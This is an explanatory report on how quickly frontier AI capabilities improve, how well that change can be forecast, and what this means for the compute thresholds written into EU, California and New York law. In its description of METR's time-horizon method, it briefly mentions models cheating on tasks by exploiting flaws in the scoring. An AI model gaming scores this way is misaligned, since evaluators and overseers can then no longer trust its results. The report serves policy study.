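# How Predictable Is Short-Term Change in Frontier AI Capabilities, and What Does It Mean for Fixed Legal Definitions?

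## What is a frontier model, and why do laws define it by computing power?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from translation to programming, and its capability is what it can do, judged by tests or everyday use. The set of frontier models keeps changing. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, lists seven as of May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The Anthropic model on the list was Claude Opus 4.7, but by September the company was selling Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

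The European Union, California and New York place special duties on the developers of the most advanced models. All three identify these models chiefly by a fixed computation threshold, which is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the EU and ten times as many, 10^26, in the two states. What these thresholds capture depends on how developers make a model and what they use the computation for.

### How developers make a model

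A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a network that turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these parameters. In the first and usually largest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of data, mostly text split into words or parts of words called tokens. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

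Post-training is all the training that follows, and it makes the model better at tasks. Developers may show the model selected examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training process reinforces whatever led to the attempts with the best grades. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the computation for reinforcement learning into generating the attempts, grading them and updating the parameters. A good part of the computation therefore goes to producing the model's own output rather than to updating its parameters.

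Until recently, post-training added little to a model's total training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at about 1% of pretraining compute in the usual case and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study of the same name that Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cite an estimate of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built to reason step by step. They say they would probably not have predicted this a year earlier. In one developer's documented pipeline, reinforcement learning alone took 17% of the compute, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) expects that share to grow. In the experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20%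 to about 28% as the compute budget grew, but the largest model tested had only 680 million parameters, so these figures are a weak guide to frontier models.

A model also uses computation each time it answers a query. This inference compute is tiny for a single answer compared with a training run, but over hundreds of millions of users the total can exceed the training run by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more computation per answer but also get better results from the same model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier gains came mostly from bigger models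 and more pretraining.

A compute threshold usually refers only to the final training run, which accounts for a fairly small share of the computing a frontier developer does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, also Chinese. The rest went to things such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Research and development also appears to take up most of Anthropic's compute spending. Tom's Hardware calculated from the company's stock-market filing that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

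### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and on that analogy FLOP per second is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler use the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week and would take about 10,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

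For pretraining there is a standard estimate that needs only two inputs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Erben and colleagues explain that the 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. To make a prediction, the model passes the token forward through the network, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The software then runs a backward pass to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter, which brings the total to six.

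Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American threshold of 10^26. Training it on 42 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold. So would training it on 40 trillion if post-training used a fifth of the total compute and the law counted that stage, since the total would then be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The formula should include only the parameters that are active for a given token. Many recent models consist of numerous sub-networks and send each token through a few of them. Arcee Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters in total but uses 13 billion per token (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). Using the total in the formula would overstate the model's pretraining compute about thirtyfold.

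The estimate is crude but works well. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts. The formula also matches an example in the European Commission's guidance, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The example has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, and six times their product is the 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP that the guidance gives.

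A second method estimates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and the fraction of top speed the chips actually achieved. Erben and colleagues put that fraction at 20% to 60%. At 40% of top speed, the 400-billion-parameter model above would need roughly 31,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. The two methods normally agree to within a factor of two, which is much smaller than the factor of ten between the thresholds in force.

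### Measuring what a model can do

Capability has no unit like the FLOP. The most common measure is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Benchmarks are cheap to run and their results are easy to compare, but they become saturated as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that its scores no longer distinguish between them or show that a new model is better than the last. Microsoft AI (2026) reported that its model MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a set of problems from a mathematics competition for American school students. Even a much better model could gain at most three points. The same model scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, which left room to measure further progress.

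Scores can also mislead before a test is saturated. If the questions or their answers have leaked into the training data, the model may be recalling answers rather than working them out. Good results on well-defined test questions also do not always carry over to messy work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evaluation gap.

Time horizons are an attempt to measure something closer to real work. Researchers record how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, often 50%. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports that in tests by the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 reached 50% on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. METR let o3 read and write about 16 million tokens per task. The result might well have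 been lower with a much smaller token budget, so a time horizon depends on the inference budget as well as the model.

Evaluators also compare models directly with experts. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, enough for a gold medal. Such a comparison is easy to understand, but it covers one field on one occasion. Like every test of capability, it can be done only after the model exists.

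### Why the law counts operations

A law that applies only to the most capable models has to define them clearly enough for a company to tell whether its next product qualifies. "At or near the highest level reached so far" is too vague for that. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the problems a vague definition would cause. Some companies would do more than the law requires out of caution, while others would unknowingly do too little and face penalties. The public would face weaker protection, more expensive enforcement and lawsuits over who the law covers.

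Compute gives such a law a measurable quantity on which to base its definition. Heim and Koessler made the fullest early case for using it, and much of their argument is about timing. A large training run ties up tens of thousands of chips, so developers plan it in detail and can estimate its compute in advance from the number of parameters and tokens. The law can therefore impose duties before the model exists, such as guarding it against theft during training, whereas a benchmark can't be run until there is a model to test.

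The cost of computation also keeps small developers out of scope, since a university group or a start-up with modest funds will not cross the threshold by accident. Heim and Koessler estimated that chip rental cost about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10^26. The full cost is higher, because their estimate assumed what they called a rather optimistic price and left out staff and experiments.

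Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used, and compute is harder to game than a benchmark score. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without learning anything about the model's design. A developer who trains with less compute to stay under the threshold will, with the same methods, get a weaker model, which is roughly the outcome the law is meant to produce. With a benchmark, a developer could hold down the score on one test and leave the model about as capable as before.

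Defining frontier models by compute makes sense only if compute is related to capability, and this is the most contested part of the argument. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, in which a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls quite smoothly as training compute rises. Capability tends to rise as loss falls, but much less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Erben and colleagues judge that compute is a fair guide to average performance across many tasks but a poor guide to performance on any particular task. There are also exceptions among the most advanced models. GPT-5 took less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

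A model's risk depends on its capability, on who uses it and on how well society can defend itself. Compute is therefore a proxy for loss, loss for capability, and capability for risk, and Heim and Koessler themselves call the result a "very crude proxy". The researcher Sara Hooker had criticized compute thresholds on this ground in 2024 and warned that they might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler conceded much of her premise but replied that she had misjudged what the thresholds are for.

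In their account, a compute threshold is an initial filter that picks out a small group of models for closer scrutiny. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, which is useful even if the model turns out to be harmless. Which costly safeguards the developer must keep then depends on the results, not the FLOP count. The cruder the measure, the lighter and more reversible the duties it triggers should be. Other fields also use initial filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carries out a full ecological assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms once they reach 45 million monthly users, although platforms don't suddenly become dangerous at that size.

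This claim is modest, and fairly strong for that reason. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the European Commission takes a similar view in its guidelines, calling training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable one for now. It matters little if a filter lets some harmless models through to the next stage. The filter fails if it misses the dangerous ones or catches too many models for the regulator to examine properly.

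Whether a number fixed in law can avoid both failures for years depends partly on how fast capabilities change over a few months and whether anyone can foresee the change. If progress were rapid but predictable, legislators could write a timetable of future thresholds into the law, whereas even slow progress, if it were unpredictable, would require someone with the power to amend the law. It also depends on what developers can build with a given amount of computation, which keeps changing while a threshold of 10^26 FLOP stays the same.

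## How much do frontier AI capabilities change in a few months?

By most measures, frontier models improve a great deal in half a year. At the latest estimated rate, the length of the software tasks that the best models can complete triples about every six months. On one very hard mathematics benchmark, the best score rose from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months. Most of these measures come from programming and mathematics, though, where developers have concentrated their efforts and a computer can check the answers. Other kinds of work are harder to measure, and models may be improving at them more slowly.

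### Time horizons

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR tests models on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the original set, the shortest task took people about a second and the longest took 16 hours. Each task is self-contained and has a result that a program can score. According to its page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a few very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. The model being tested attempts each task six times, with software that lets it use tools. Reviewers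 look for attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

METR then fits a curve to the results, in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is 1 and the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%. METR first put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply a very flat curve, on which the model would fail a fifth of the time on half-hour tasks yet complete about 30% of tasks that take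 a person 20 hours.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The model has roughly even odds across tasks of that length overall, but not on each one. Under the first version of the test, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who have never seen the project before, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

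Kwa and colleagues (2025) estimated that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) revised the estimate after expanding its test from 170 to 228 tasks and increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days (95% confidence interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 days on the old tasks for largely the same models. Changing the test therefore shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper.

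The title of METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. No model reached the required standard on work that depends on judgment.

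Small differences in doubling time add up quickly. The table gives the growth in task length that each estimate implies if the trend holds.

| Doubling time | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (since 2019, 2025 paper) | 1.3× | 1.8× | 3.3× | 5.9× |
| 131 days (since 2023, January 2026 update) | 1.6× | 2.6× | 6.9× | 18× |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 1.8× | 3.2× | 10× | 32× |

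The January confidence interval alone allows anything from about fivefold to elevenfold growth in a year.

The uncertainty is larger for a single model. The January estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, which is equivalent to about nine months of frontier progress at 131 days per doubling. Time horizons are therefore much better for measuring a trend over years than for determining whether this spring's model is more capable than last autumn's.

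Part of the trouble is a shortage of long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The frontier had already reached roughly 17 hours in April, according to Globaia, a website that charts data on AI. The November update includes much longer tasks, but the shortage will return, because each doubling of the horizon requires tasks twice as long, and people must be timed on them.

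METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a looser version of the method to tasks outside software, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and the data for many of these areas were less robust. Even within software, performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar gap at the research organisation Epoch AI, which tried six models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

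### One index for many benchmarks

Epoch AI points out that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single one can track progress for long. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines results from more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, Epoch can jointly estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. This lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

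The scale has no natural unit, and only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to early 2025, the best models without step-by-step reasoning gained about 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it gains 3.5 points in three months and 21 in eighteen months, slightly more than the 20-point difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

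Progress over a particular three months can differ greatly from this average. Between 5 February and 23 April 2026, the highest score rose by 5.5 points, from 156.2 to 161.7. Claude Fable 5 raised it to 162.5 on 9 June, and no model that Epoch had scored by the start of September beat that. After GPT-4 came out, no model beat it for almost a year, and the first to do so scored only 0.3 points higher. Progress looks uneven partly because developers improve their models continuously but release them in steps, and partly because of measurement error. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the uncertainty in one score is about as large as an average quarter's progress.

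Scores rose sharply in the autumn. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 points, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Globaia. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, gives about 168.6 for the end of November, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.0 to 174.7. Fable 5.2 is within that range, near the top. The comparison is approximate because Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests, which can shift older scores by a few points.

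Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress sped up in 2024, using the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the exercise. On the first three measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards predicted nearly as well, so the results support an acceleration but don't establish its exact shape.

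WeirdML scores showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused recent reinforcement learning on these conditions. The researchers had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so they could easily have missed a change. Still, the result fits their wider warning that the three accelerating measures concentrate on mathematics and programming. Such work suits reinforcement learning because a computer can grade it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models struggled to learn from experience in another Epoch test, a complex board game.

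Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to all such numbers. He argues that AI capability has no proper scale, meaning one on which each extra unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Scores can usually rank models correctly, but they can't establish how much better one is than another. Progress in the same models may look explosive when measured by a time horizon that doubles every few months and steady when measured by an index that climbs 14 points a year. This objection weakens any claim that progress is "twice as fast", since the rate depends on the scale, but it applies much less to a claim such as "this model can do a task that last year's models couldn't".

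### Fast change on single tests

Scores on individual tests often change far more abruptly than the index. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated.

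In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October the agents it uses internally, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are real tasks, which is an advantage over a benchmark, but it also means that their mix can change. Even with the same model, the success rate rises if staff learn which tasks the agents are good at and hand over more of those, and falls if staff start giving them harder tasks.

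Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested something closer to judgment in *TasteVal*. A model designs experiments and draws conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments. The score reflects how much computation the model needs to make progress. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Efficiency on the test has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, the best models of ten months earlier would have needed roughly four times as much computation as the best human attempt. The test does not cover choosing which research question to pursue.

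Anthropic's internal tests show similar changes. On its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. In another test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up roughly threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold eleven months later.

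Dangerous capabilities can change just as quickly. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81% on a hacking test, up from 33% for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). If the predecessor was Kimi K3, released on 16 July, the increase took about fourteen weeks. The score would have been 90.5% if Moonshot had not removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The percentage doesn't show how much harm the model could do in practice, where defenders respond and systems differ from those in the test. Outside the laboratory, however, Epoch AI found that disclosures of software flaws spiked after the arrival of Claude Mythos, which suggests that AI is finding them on a large scale.

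### How a smooth index can hide a jump

Steady progress on an index and a sudden rise on one test are perfectly compatible. In Epoch's mathematics index, for example, a model's chance of answering a question correctly follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the question, and a determines how sharply the score changes as C passes D. A substantial improvement in capability raises the score a lot when C is near D, but barely raises it when C is far below or far above D.

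FrontierMath Tier 4 can illustrate this if we treat the whole benchmark as a single question of this kind. Suppose that C rose at a constant rate over the fourteen months between the two scores. The score would then climb from 5% to 20% in a little over three months, from 20% to 80% in just under six, and from 80% to 97.6% in another five. Someone who looked only at the scores would see a surge in the middle, even though C rose at the same rate throughout. The actual scores may have followed a different path.

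Performance on a single task can change more abruptly than this, since models often go from always failing a task to always completing it. An average over hundreds of tasks smooths out these jumps and mixes different skills. GPT-6 Astra's overall score of 166 combines 170 on mathematics with 164 on software engineering, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher on software engineering, at 167. A general index can therefore give little warning of the specific danger a law addresses, such as hacking. The index may rise by its usual three or four points in the quarter when a model first becomes able to break into a well-defended system.

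### METR's study of Anthropic

All these measures except the companies' own figures rely mainly on publicly available models. Developers also have unreleased models, and METR has examined how fast those are improving at one company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared on 5 November, after METR staff had worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and the company's own analyses, and they held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, according to long extracts from the report in thezvi's newsletter.

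METR's main conclusion is that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This range is the team's judgment after weighing all the evidence, though its members disagreed to some extent.

The main published evidence is a trend fitted to the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI, which measures progress on benchmarks. The models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025. Since then they have gained about 29 points a year, as Globaia reports from METR's chart. METR estimates that the new rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

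METR's estimate is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 times that Anthropic reported in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR's figure includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. An outside observer with access only to released models would have seen less of the change.

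Adding other companies' models to the data lowers the acceleration to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been behind the frontier in 2025, so that part of its later progress was catching up. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, in which case the lower figure is misleading. When Mythos appeared, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had also raised the possibility of catching up, and suggested that Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not keep repeating. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it measured. This matters for laws based on compute, because Anthropic's capabilities began improving faster without a matching change in compute growth.

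METR guesses that the use of AI in Anthropic's own research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very uncertain about the number and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. AI mostly assisted human researchers. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions.

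The estimate rests on more than staff impressions, which suggested a much larger gain. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive as normal. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster individual doesn't make a whole company faster by the same factor. Anthropic's engineers were also producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

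In August, Anthropic had said it did not believe AI was making its research twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). This does not necessarily contradict METR's conclusion, because METR estimated the total increase in the pace of progress, including the part not due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone speeds progress up by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8. METR still judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the overall acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

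Outsiders can't check most of this. Under the terms of the study, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. From METR's report of about 100 pages, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the findings. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

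The redactions make the 80% figure particularly hard to assess because they remove most of the material behind the guess. The benchmark trend is firmer, but the index favours tasks that a computer can verify, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR thinks it could instead be underestimating the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds progress up again. It saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study and it is not confident in this conclusion.

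The published data fit a one-time jump to a faster pace as well as they fit a process in which each improvement speeds up the next. After a one-time jump, another year at the new pace would bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate. If each improvement speeds up the next, it would bring more. The study surprised people who follow the field closely, including some at METR, whose team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

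### Google DeepMind's contrary report

A few weeks before METR published its study, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI was writing most of the company's production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and greater investment in its organisation.

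Both findings may be right. They concern different companies, which may have adopted AI in their research at different speeds, and each comes from an internal index with its own selection of tests. An index with fewer of the tasks at which models have recently improved would show a steadier trend. Google DeepMind was also reporting on itself, while METR had outside researchers look at Anthropic's data. Their disagreement is a good reason not to apply METR's factor of two to the whole industry.

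By the end of November, Google DeepMind's emphasis had changed. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in the company's recent gains. His remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, and it does not necessarily contradict the October report. The pace of progress can stay the same while AI does a growing share of the research, if each new gain takes more work than the last.

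## How well can such change be forecast a year ahead?

Accuracy depends on what is being forecast. Developers can predict a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, quite accurately before training it. Average performance across many benchmarks is harder to predict, though some forecasters have come close a year ahead. Nobody can reliably predict when models will gain a particular ability, such as breaking into a well-defended system, and a model's danger depends mostly on particular abilities. Since 2021, forecasters have usually underestimated progress, but a few well-known forecasts overestimated it.

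### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more parameters, data and computation. The curves were close to power laws, in which every tenfold increase in an input cuts the loss by roughly the same percentage. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the result in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

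loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can guess every next word of a text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. The estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

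DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and its loss under the formula is about 1.94. With ten times the computation, split so that parameters and tokens each grow about 3.2-fold, the loss would fall to about 1.86. This means that the geometric mean probability the model assigns to the correct next token would rise from 14.4% to 15.5%. A developer can calculate this before spending the money, but nobody can tell from it whether the larger model will do anything the smaller one couldn't.

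Such extrapolation can work across large differences in computation. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) still describes scaling laws as highly precise for overall loss. But the constants in Hoffmann's formula are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data they had reconstructed from a chart in Hoffmann's paper and got clearly different values.

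A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the amount of data and compute used to train it by a known method. To forecast next year's frontier, forecasters must also guess how much compute developers will use and what better methods they will find. The laws above also cover only pretraining, while a growing share of recent improvement has come from post-training and inference compute.

Even for pretraining, predicting capability from loss depends on the data mix. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar capabilities, even with randomised architectures, as long as the mix of pretraining data stays the same. Developers change that mix, so models from different companies can have the same loss but different capabilities. Even within one mix, the relationship is not always predictable, and on some tasks models with lower loss perform worse.

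### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic noted that developers could predict the loss of new models but were repeatedly surprised by what the models could do. In one of their examples, three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%.

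In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples from several model families. If they were right, tests of today's models might give a regulator no warning of what somewhat larger models will do.

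Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of a correct answer = p^10

At p = 60% the model scores 0.6%, at 80% it scores 11%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The model gets steadily better at each token, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jumps largely disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

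This explains many of the curves, but it is of limited help to forecasters. All-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice, because a program with one wrong line may not run and an attack that gets through nine of ten defences has still failed. Partial credit can show that an ability is developing, but only if someone has picked a suitable measure in advance. Schaeffer and colleagues were working with abilities that people already knew about. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on some of these tasks improved before the score did, but they pointed out that this didn't predict the model size at which the score would rise sharply.

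Schaeffer and colleagues studied this difficulty in a second paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). "Downstream" refers to performance on actual tasks, as opposed to loss. They looked at multiple-choice tests, where a model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability. The probability of the correct option rises fairly predictably with compute, but the score also depends on the probability of each wrong option, so a forecaster has to predict those probabilities too. For example, if the correct option goes from 20% to 30% in a larger model while a wrong one goes from 15% to 35%, the larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct option a higher probability than the smaller model did.

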